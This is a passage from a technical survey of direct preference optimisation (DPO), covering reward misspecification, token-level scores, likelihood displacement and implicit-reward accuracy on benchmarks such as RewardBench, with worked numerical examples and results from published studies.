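Choices can also pass this test when they partly reflect something other than quality. Inattentive raters may fall back on a habit, such as picking the more concise answer or the one in a familiar format. If the habit works like a fixed bonus for each response, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. The fitted reward then ranks a worse answer higher whenever its bonus outweighs the difference in quality that raters noticed. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance, and better training would only reproduce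 it more accurately.

### When the policy cannot represent the reward

The theorem also assumes the policy can assign any probability to any response. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out what DPO learns in that case, assuming unlimited preference data generated from a true reward and perfect optimisation.

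DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards the policy can produce, picking the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. The distance is a KL divergence summed over pairs of responses, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the distance is zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the learned reward depends on the mix of comparisons in the data.

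Their example has three responses, here called D, E and F, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for D, E and F are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes D more likely and E less likely. No value of $\theta$ can produce the correct order, which is E, D, F, because F always ranks between D and E.

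Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. People choose D 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting $\beta\theta = 1$. That lowers E, the best response, even though almost no comparisons include it. If most comparisons are between D and E instead, DPO sets $\beta\theta = -0.5$.

| Difference in reward | True | Learned, mostly D–F pairs | Learned, mostly D–E pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
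| D minus F | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| E minus D | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| E minus F | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

With mostly D–F pairs and $\beta = 1$, the probability of E falls from 33% to 9%, and the policy's average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average, even with the same one-parameter policy. Gopalan and colleagues treat the case with mostly D–E pairs as the desired outcome because E ranks highest, but D and F are in the wrong order. If D–E and E–F pairs are equally common, the more damaging reversal, in which DPO ranks D above E, occurs only when D–F pairs outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1.

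Reward accuracy could easily miss this error. On held-out data with the same mix of pairs, nearly every pair would be D against F, and the implicit reward would order those correctly. The error would appear only on a test with more comparisons involving E.

It is unclear how badly this affects models with billions of parameters, because the general analysis holds only for policies close to the reference model, and a one-parameter policy is far less flexible than a language model. Some indirect evidence comes from AuxDPO, a variant of DPO by Gopalan and colleagues. It gives each training response an adjustable correction to its reward, so the policy doesn't have to represent the whole reward by itself. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly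 before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. A gain this large is consistent with the diagnosis, but the corrections could also have helped in another way, such as by compensating for labelling errors.

The comparison with RLHF generously assumes that RLHF's explicit reward model learns the true reward, but that model can be misspecified too. The analysis does establish that an implicit and an explicit reward trained on identical labels can disagree even without any noise, because the two models can represent different sets of rewards.

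### Does DPO assume that the preferred response is more probable?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* makes a more basic objection. It argues that DPO's derivation contains a hidden assumption, namely that the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Writing $\delta$ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the optimal policy satisfies

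$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is negative and the assumption fails. The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in that case.

The three-response example can test this. For C against B, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is $\log(0.1/0.3)$, or −1.10, and the reward difference divided by $\beta$ is 1. So $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is −0.10, and the assumption fails. But DPO's formula for the probability that people choose C, $\sigma(\beta(\delta_{\pi^*} - \delta_{\text{ref}}))$, still gives the correct value, $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. The derivation needs the difference between the two log-ratios to equal the difference in reward, and this holds whichever response is more probable.

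The paper's appendix concedes that the substitution works whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and bases the claim on the training objective. DPO's loss on a labelled pair always falls as the preferred response gains probability, so the paper argues that DPO will move past the RLHF optimum. The proof takes the optimal policy, shifts some probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and shows that the loss falls.

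That calculation counts only the labels that favour the preferred response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of people choose B over C, and their labels pull the other way. With both kinds of label, the expected loss for a margin $m$ is

$$-0.73 \log \sigma(m) - 0.27 \log \sigma(-m)$$

DPO's expected loss is 0.58 at the correct margin of 1 and rises to 0.66 at a margin of 2. Overshooting therefore increases the loss, and the optimal RLHF policy also minimises it. If the dataset contained only labels favouring C, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. The same would happen with C against A, a pair for which the assumption holds, since the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.34 and A 0.28. The margin grows without limit because the labels are one-sided, the problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified, and not because the reference model favours the wrong response.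 The theorem's "if and only if" therefore doesn't hold under the paper's own Bradley–Terry assumption.

The paper's account of what a positive margin means is better supported. It defines an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour the preferred response more than the reference model did but still give it a lower probability than the rejected one. The optimal policy in the example is in that space for B and C. Neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees that the preferred response will be the more likely one.

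The situation could be common. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often reference models based on Llama-3-8B gave the rejected response in UltraFeedback the higher total log-probability. The figure was about 45% even for a model that had already had preference training. This is an upper limit on how often the assumption fails, because a large enough difference in reward can offset the gap in the reference model's log-probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 1 offsets a gap of 10. Some of the 45% may reflect length, since the totals were not adjusted for it.

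The remedy in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a bonus to the training objective for making the preferred response more probable. In one experiment where both methods started from deliberately misaligned reference models, DPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. So the bonus may well be useful, even though DPO's derivation doesn't require it. However, in CPO the policy's log-ratio margin equals the reward difference plus an amount that varies by pair, so the margin alone no longer estimates the reward difference.

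### Scores for single tokens

A response's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, which makes it tempting to read each token's share as a judgment on that token. Rafailov and colleagues work out when this is justified. They treat writing as a series of decisions, in which the state $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far and each action $a$ adds a token. If the policy is optimal for a reward $r$, then

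$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token. $V^*$ is the value of a state, the highest expected total of future reward minus KL penalty that a policy can achieve from that point. People usually judge only the finished response, so $r(s,a)$ is zero until the last token. Every earlier token's score is then the change in value from adding that token, which is called an advantage in reinforcement learning.

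To see this in the earlier example, let response A be "No", B be "Yes, sometimes" and C be "Yes, often", and count each word as a token.

| Token | Reference probability | Optimal policy | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| "Yes" | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| "sometimes", after "Yes" | 0.75 | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| "often", after "Yes" | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The value is 0.77 before the first word and 1.36 after "Yes", a rise of 0.59. Ending with "sometimes" gives a reward of 1, which is 0.36 less than the value after "Yes". So "sometimes" has a negative score, even though the full response has a positive score, because a better ending was available. The token scores still add up to 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. The sum for an unfinished response is also meaningful, since it equals the value of the current text minus the value of the prompt.

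Even an optimal policy's token scores don't show which tokens earned a response its reward. If "Yes" earned 1 point immediately and "often" earned 1 more, the totals would still be 1 for B and 2 for C, and no score in the table would change.

If the policy isn't optimal for people's preferences, the equation still holds for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that any language model is optimal for *some* token-level reward, though that reward may not be well behaved. But a token's score then need not measure how much the token changes the prospects of pleasing a reader. The value of "Yes" depends on every way the sentence could continue, and the training data may contain few of them. Suppose the only labelled comparisons in the example are between A and C. A policy could match them perfectly by raising the probability of "Yes" and leaving the probabilities of "sometimes" and "often"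 after it unchanged. It would score "No" at −1.27, "Yes" at 0.73 and both endings at zero. The margin between C and A would be the correct 2, but C's whole score would come from its first word, and B would have the same score as C.

There is little evidence on the token scores of real models. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts and scored two summaries of a post about a salary negotiation. One was accurate, and in the other they had changed the salary offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors. They describe this as a qualitative observation and call for a larger study. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using a pair of UltraFeedback responses. DPO's token scores were imprecise, while a modified method,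 DPO-BMC, gave more credit to the important words and penalised the incorrect ones. Each demonstration uses only a handful of examples, and the second paper proposes a competitor to DPO.

A less direct test uses search. According to the theory, searching for the most likely continuation under a DPO policy is the same as searching for the highest reward after the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on 256 test posts with beam search, which keeps several partial summaries at each step. With GPT-4 as judge, keeping five raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward, as one would expect if the policy were optimal for a reward that only partly matches people's preferences.

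Later methods try to train token scores more directly. *TokenRatio* (2026) observes that two of them, TDPO and TIS-DPO, still start from a preference between whole responses and spread it over the tokens. Its method defines a preference at each point in the text but also learns from labels on complete responses.

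## Log-probability studies: agreement with what the model is likely to say

A response can have the highest implicit reward without being the one the policy is most likely to write. How often the rankings by reward and by likelihood differ depends on how strongly the reference model favoured one response and how far training moved the policy. Studies of released models and of training runs have found that the rankings differ about half the time.

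### Likelihood ranking accuracy in released models

Chen and colleagues calculated likelihood ranking accuracy for 14 open models, from GPT-2 to models with about 7 billion parameters. Four of the models had been trained with DPO or RLHF. The researchers sampled 1,000 test examples from each of six preference datasets, whose labels came from human raters, upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, or GPT-4.

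Most of the preference-trained models scored below 60%, whether the ranking used total or average log-probability. Three of them can be compared with a version of the same model that had not had preference training:

| Model | HH-RLHF, average | HH-RLHF, total | Alpaca Farm, average | Alpaca Farm, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 49.5% | 46.2% | 54.5% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 50.9% | 46.5% | 54.3% | 42.1% |
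| Tulu 2 7B before DPO | 51.8% | 46.7% | 53.2% | 41.9% |
| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 51.4% | 46.1% | 53.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, base model | 52.1% | 46.3% | 53.0% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, after RLHF | 52.0% | 46.2% | 53.4% | 40.2% |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, and the Alpaca Farm validation set contains several human votes on each pair. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and no difference between versions is much larger. The totals fall below 50% probably because people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower total log-probabilities.

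Zephyr did no better on UltraFeedback, the dataset its developers used for DPO. This test is harder because a model has to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing achieves 4.2% of the time. Using averages, Zephyr got the order right 2.7% of the time before DPO and 3.5% after it.

The exception was a synthetic dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, on which 13 of the 14 models scored between 81% and 95% using averages. GPT-2 scored 81.5% without preference training, so the high scores probably reflect how easy the pairs are.

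Chen and colleagues also estimated how well the models would rank responses if training had worked perfectly. The estimate requires the share of raters who preferred each response, so they used Alpaca Farm. For Zephyr, the median estimate across five values of $\beta$ was 98% using averages and 99% using totals, compared with actual figures of 54% and 42%. Across the four preference-trained models, the gap between the actual figure and the median estimate ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

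The ideal figures are probably too high. Each pair had only four votes, and the calculation treats a unanimous vote as agreement by about 99.9% of all raters. But if 75% of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it 32% of the time. The lowest estimate for totals is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta = 10$, the largest value tested, even a unanimous vote would shift the log-probability gap between the two responses by only 0.7. Zephyr's reference model ranked 41.5% of pairs correctly, so reaching the reported minimum of 90% would require almost half of all pairs to have gaps below 0.7, which is implausible for responses that are often dozens of tokens long.

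### What perfect training does to a misranked pair

Two theorems explain why DPO can reduce its loss without changing which response is more probable. The first takes the earlier formula for the optimal policy's log-probability gap and replaces the reward difference with the log-odds of the raters' choices. If a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, then

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

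Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 20 nats (units of natural logarithms) higher than for the preferred one, which makes the rejected response about 485 million times as probable. If 75% of raters choose the preferred response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last term is $10 \times \log 3$, or 11.0 nats. The optimal policy therefore still favours the rejected response by 9.0 nats, a factor of about 8,200. The margin in implicit reward is $0.1 \times 11.0$, or 1.1, which corresponds to the same 75% chance of choosing the preferred response. The implicit reward therefore ranks this pair correctly where the likelihood does not, even though training succeeded.

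The optimal policy would favour the preferred response only if more than 88% of raters preferred it, or if $\beta$ were below 0.055, which would let the policy move further from the reference model.

The second theorem gives how low the loss on a pair must be for the policy to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. If the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability $c$ nats higher than the chosen one, the loss must be at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Here $\beta c$ is 2, so the threshold is 0.13.

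| Stage | Log-probability gap (preferred minus rejected) | Margin in implicit reward | Loss on the label favouring the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −20.0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Optimal policy | −9.0 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Responses equally probable | 0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

Going from the second row to the third would overshoot the optimum and raise the loss, averaged over all raters, from 0.56 to 0.63.

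A training pair with a single label doesn't have this safeguard. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The margin grew steadily even on pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly and the policy still ranked wrongly. When validation loss was lowest, which is when a developer would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started out wrong. Rankings improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit. Because these were training pairs, a failure to generalise can't explain the result.

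Many of the hardest pairs are extreme cases of the length effect. In one, a user thanks the assistant for advice about choosing a VPN, and the rejected response is "You're welcome" while the preferred one is a long paragraph of further tips. Pythia's reference model gave the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, reversing that order would take an implicit reward margin of 46, equivalent to near certainty that every rater prefers the paragraph. The implicit reward agreed with the likelihood and not with the label, since the loss on this pair was 3.05 and any loss above 0.69 means a negative margin.

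IPO has the same limitation. With $\tau = 0.1$ its target is a shift of only 5 nats, so a perfectly trained IPO model would still favour the rejected response in the example by 15 nats.

### SimPO and the mismatch with average likelihood

Meng and colleagues compared rankings by implicit reward with rankings by average log-probability per token, using a Mistral 7B model they had trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability. Because these are averages, the disagreement can't be explained by longer responses having lower total log-probabilities. Averaging doesn't remove the influence of length entirely, though, because the DPO model's average log-probability had a rank correlation of 0.59 with response length on held-out data.

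Meng and colleagues suspected that this mismatch, which SimPO removes by design, made DPO perform worse. They compared the two methods on two benchmarks in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against those of a GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general questions, and Arena-Hard has 500 technical queries. Only AlpacaEval 2 adjusts the win rate for length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
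|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

SimPO won all eight comparisons, but closer agreement between score and likelihood is probably not the main reason. When Meng and colleagues removed the length adjustment, the score became the total log-probability, which ranks responses exactly as their total likelihood does. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate for Mistral 7B Base then dropped from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Three other methods, RRHF, SLiC and CPO, also score responses by the policy's log-probability with no reference model, and they reached between 9.8% and 11.6% with the same starting model. Setting SimPO's target margin to zero also reduced its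 win rate, from 21.5% to 16.8%, so the margin matters too.

SimPO's advantage may also depend on the setting. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple tests.

### Scoring without the reference model

Removing the reference model from the score should reduce accuracy only slightly if the disagreement between implicit reward and likelihood were just noise. The table below shows the accuracy of 14 released models, nearly all known to have been trained with DPO, on a benchmark of labelled response pairs. Responses are scored by implicit reward in the first column and by the policy's total log-probability alone in the second. The last four columns show the change in accuracy on each part of the benchmark, in percentage points. "Hard chat" includes pairs in which a well-written answer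 responds to a slightly different question.

| Model | With reference | Without | Change | Safety | Hard chat | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −18.0 | −35.3 | −28.5 | −1.6 | −6.4 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −15.9 | −36.5 | −19.0 | +2.2 | −10.3 |
| Zephyr 7B Alpha | 78.6 | 65.6 | −13.0 | −31.0 | −10.5 | +0.6 | −10.9 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −15.6 | −48.7 | −21.2 | +13.7 | −6.1 |
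| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 76.1 | 61.3 | −14.8 | −32.1 | −20.9 | +5.7 | −12.0 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −10.9 | −18.3 | −16.6 | +0.5 | −9.2 |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 74.9 | 61.4 | −13.6 | −34.0 | −22.0 | +3.4 | −1.7 |
| Matter 0.1 7B | 72.7 | 59.6 | −13.1 | −23.1 | −23.3 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | −8.1 | −26.8 | −30.7 | −0.2 | +25.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 72.0 | 65.3 | −6.6 | −30.6 | −29.1 | +2.5 | +30.7 |
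| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | −4.5 | −27.9 | −29.9 | +3.9 | +35.8 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 70.4 | 62.4 | −7.9 | −9.8 | −15.9 | +5.4 | −11.5 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr 1.6B | 70.2 | 60.2 | −10.0 | −16.9 | −9.7 | +3.1 | −16.2 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −9.8 | −25.3 | −13.7 | +6.1 | −6.1 |

Every model did worse without the reference model, by an average of 11.6 points. The change in a response's probability during training therefore predicts the labels better than the final probability does. The drop was largest on safety, where many pairs consist of a refusal and a harmful answer.

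Reasoning barely changed, and often improved slightly. Many of the reasoning pairs are pieces of code that differ by only one or two tokens, so length and style can't separate them. A correct program may be more probable than the same program with a bug, which would leave little for the reference term to correct.

The Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points on ordinary chat when scored without the reference model. Their developers didn't clearly document which reference model they had used, so the testers may have subtracted the wrong model's log-probabilities. In a separate check, using a similar but incorrect reference model lowered accuracy to about chance.

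The scores of 60% to 67% without a reference model are higher than the 40% to 47% that Chen and colleagues found with total log-probability, but the benchmark's design helps total log-probability, which favours short responses. The designers chose preferred responses that were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, to stop reward models from succeeding by favouring length.

### When both responses become less probable

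The margin can grow even as the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected response's by 25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.5, so the margin is 2.0, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred responses' log-probability during successful training "likelihood displacement". This displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

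DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that an optimal policy for DPO stays optimal if the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt are multiplied by the same factor and the probabilities of other responses change to compensate. For instance, making both responses in a pair 100 times less probable lowers each implicit reward by 0.46 when $\beta = 0.1$ but doesn't change the margin.

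#### Why some decline is expected

Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q* that the usual training recipe should make the preferred responses less probable. They start from the fact that the implicit reward is negative on average over the reference model's own responses. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses. If the fine-tuning works, those responses are typical of what the reference model writes, so their average implicit reward must also fall below zero.

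The experiments fit this account. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on summaries before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected summaries fell during DPO. Without that fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

The argument doesn't determine how far the probabilities should fall or which responses should gain. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had not been fine-tuned first, so fine-tuning is not the only cause. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that moving probability away from all the responses in the data, towards ones nobody has compared, could lead to overfitting.

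#### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one-token answers. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned the model for one round on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

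| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

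When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability mostly moved to versions of the preferred answer with different capitalisation or spacing, which is harmless, but when they had similar meanings, a word with the opposite meaning often gained probability. IPO produced similar results.

A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and each possible next token has its own vector, called an unembedding. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens is $(W_{+} - W_{-}) \cdot h$, where $W_{+}$ and $W_{-}$ are their unembeddings. Training therefore moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$. If the two unembeddings are similar, the subtraction cancels what they share, and the remaining difference can point towards an unrelated token.

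An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this happens. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" be (2, 1) and "Yes" be (−2, −1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (0, −1). Moving $h$ five units in that direction leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers the logit of "Never" by 5 and raises the logit of "Yes" by 5.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward ($\beta = 0.1$) |
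|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.00002 | −0.78 |
| Yes (not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.22 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown from 0 to 0.5, as intended, and the model now almost always says "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they add up the model's internal vectors over each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. On UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm data, the CHES score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

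#### Evidence of harm

In the clearest case, Razin and colleagues used direct preference learning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this better than adding a fine-tuning term that rewards high probability for the preferred response.

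Mathematics may be vulnerable for a related reason. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on maths and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. When a correct solution loses probability, there are therefore few other correct responses that could gain it. This explanation is plausible, but a drop in test scores alone doesn't show that displacement caused it.

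Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about financial filings with a version of DPO that uses average log-probabilities, adding a fine-tuning term to keep the preferred responses from becoming less probable. Across eight training runs, the average reward of the preferred responses barely changed, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less probable. The margin reached about 7 during training, which corresponds to each token of a rejected response becoming, on average, about a million times less probable. When Yuan measured the margin at higher numerical precision, it was about 3.

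The model's ability to extract details from filings was unaffected, but its accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. So keeping the probability of preferred responses up did not protect every skill. Yuan doesn't attribute the damage to the suppression of rejected responses, because there was no comparison run without the fine-tuning term. The model was also small, and the preferred and rejected responses in its synthetic data were easy to tell apart.

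#### Competing explanations

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces the imbalance to the shape of the logarithm. The smaller a probability is, the more its logarithm changes for a fixed change in probability. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.01, the same small change in probability changes the rejected response's logarithm 20 times as much, so the rejected response can dominate training. But a network adjusts logits rather than probabilities. The slope of each log-probability with respect to the response's own logit is 0.80 for the preferred response and 0.99 for the rejected one, a much smaller imbalance.

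Kim and colleagues put more weight on interactions between pairs. After one training step on a single pair, they found that the preferred response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, as expected. After one step on many pairs at once, a lot of the preferred responses became less probable. They attribute this to updates meant for one response also changing the probabilities of responses with related meanings.

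This seems to conflict with the single-prompt experiments, in which one pair was enough to cause severe displacement. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues looked at a single step, while Razin and colleagues followed training for longer. Kim and colleagues' formula for the change in a response's probability also includes only that response's own gradient. It therefore leaves out the effect that the preferred and rejected responses in a pair have on each other, which is the main cause of displacement in Razin and colleagues' analysis.

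Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look instead at the penalty for leaving the reference model. This KL penalty is a sum over responses, with each term proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Each term is lowest when $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. This doesn't matter when the sum covers all responses, because their probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all fall to 37% of their original values. But Pipano and colleagues prove that DPO's loss is equally consistent with an optimization problem that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. Every response in the data then ends up with at most 37% of its original probability, provided some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt,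 so that condition is easy to meet.

The proof shows that DPO's loss permits displacement, but it doesn't show that training has to produce it. The proposed remedy, SquaredPO, replaces $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. Pipano and colleagues report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO in tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries. SquaredPO also changes the score to $\beta (\log t)/t$, which peaks at $t = e$ and then declines, so a response that has become 10 times more probable scores lower than one that has become 3 times more probable. This makes the score harder to use for ranking than the usual implicit reward.

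### Whether low agreement is a fault in the score

Much of the disagreement between the implicit reward and the likelihood follows from how the implicit reward is defined. If the reference model misranks a pair by $c$ nats, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly when its margin is above zero, but the likelihood does so only when that margin exceeds $\beta c$. The two disagree when the margin is between zero and $\beta c$, and the optimal margin of 1.1 for the 20-nat pair is in that range. Chen and colleagues call the low ranking accuracy a fundamental flaw in DPO and RLHF, but both methods deliberately keep the policy close to the reference model, and ranking every pair correctly by likelihood would sometimes require giving up that constraint.

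Imperfect training probably accounts for some of the disagreement too. If the ideal ranking accuracy is close to the estimates, the released models should have improved on their starting points, but they hardly did. It is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to training, because a good estimate would require many votes per pair and each model's actual reference model and $\beta$.

Disagreement with likelihood is weak evidence against the implicit reward as a measure of preference. The benchmark results support that use, since the score matched the labels better with the reference term than without it. Because of the disagreement, though, a high score should not be read as a sign that the model will produce the response. Chen and colleagues found that even likelihood ranking accuracy tracks win rate only while the policy is close to the reference model.

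The implicit reward can also agree closely with the model's probabilities when both are wrong. In the invented example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", the implicit reward and the final probabilities rank the three words identically, and both put the wrong answer first, even though reward accuracy on the training pair is 100%. The refusal experiment suggests that the same thing can happen in a real model. Answers that complied with unsafe requests gained probability overall, so at least some of them must have had positive implicit rewards, while the refusals that lost probability had negative ones. Someone using that model to rank new answers would have ranked some harmful answers above refusals, and the margins on the training pairs would not have revealed the problem.

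## Benchmark studies of released models: agreement with held-out judgments

Agreement with the policy's own probabilities is weak evidence about what people prefer. A more direct test is reward accuracy on labelled pairs held out of training, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The meaning of a high accuracy depends on how the labels were made. When people choose between two responses, the labels reflect their tastes and mistakes. Some benchmarks treat a stronger language model's response as the better one, or rely on a language model's ratings, so a score can reach high accuracy by being higher for text that resembles a strong model's writing. Others pair a response containing a known error, such as a bug or a false statement, with one that lacks it, so the correct choice is known in advance. These labels contain little noise, but they test only whether the score is lower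 for responses with errors, and people also want other qualities in a response.

### Curated pairs and older human labels

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of implicit rewards with explicit reward models in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. They scored more than 80 models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in four parts, and on about 17,200 pairs from four older preference datasets. The earlier test of scoring without the reference model also used RewardBench.

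The table shows accuracy for Tülu 2, a family of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI that comes in three sizes. The last column gives the range for the eight explicit reward models among the 20 highest-scoring open models.

| Part | Source of the labels | Tülu 2 DPO 7B | Tülu 2 DPO 13B | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Explicit reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Stronger model's response, or a model's ratings | 97.5 | 95.8 | 97.5 | 96.9–99.4 |
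| Hard chat | Mostly pairs with a polished answer that is wrong for the prompt | 56.1 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 50.7–76.8 |
| Safety | Whether a response should refuse | 73.3 | 78.2 | 83.9 | 81.2–92.2 |
| Reasoning | Correct against faulty code or maths | 71.8 | 73.2 | 74.1 | 73.9–97.3 |
| Older datasets | People | 47.7 | 49.5 | 52.8 | 71.4–75.3 |

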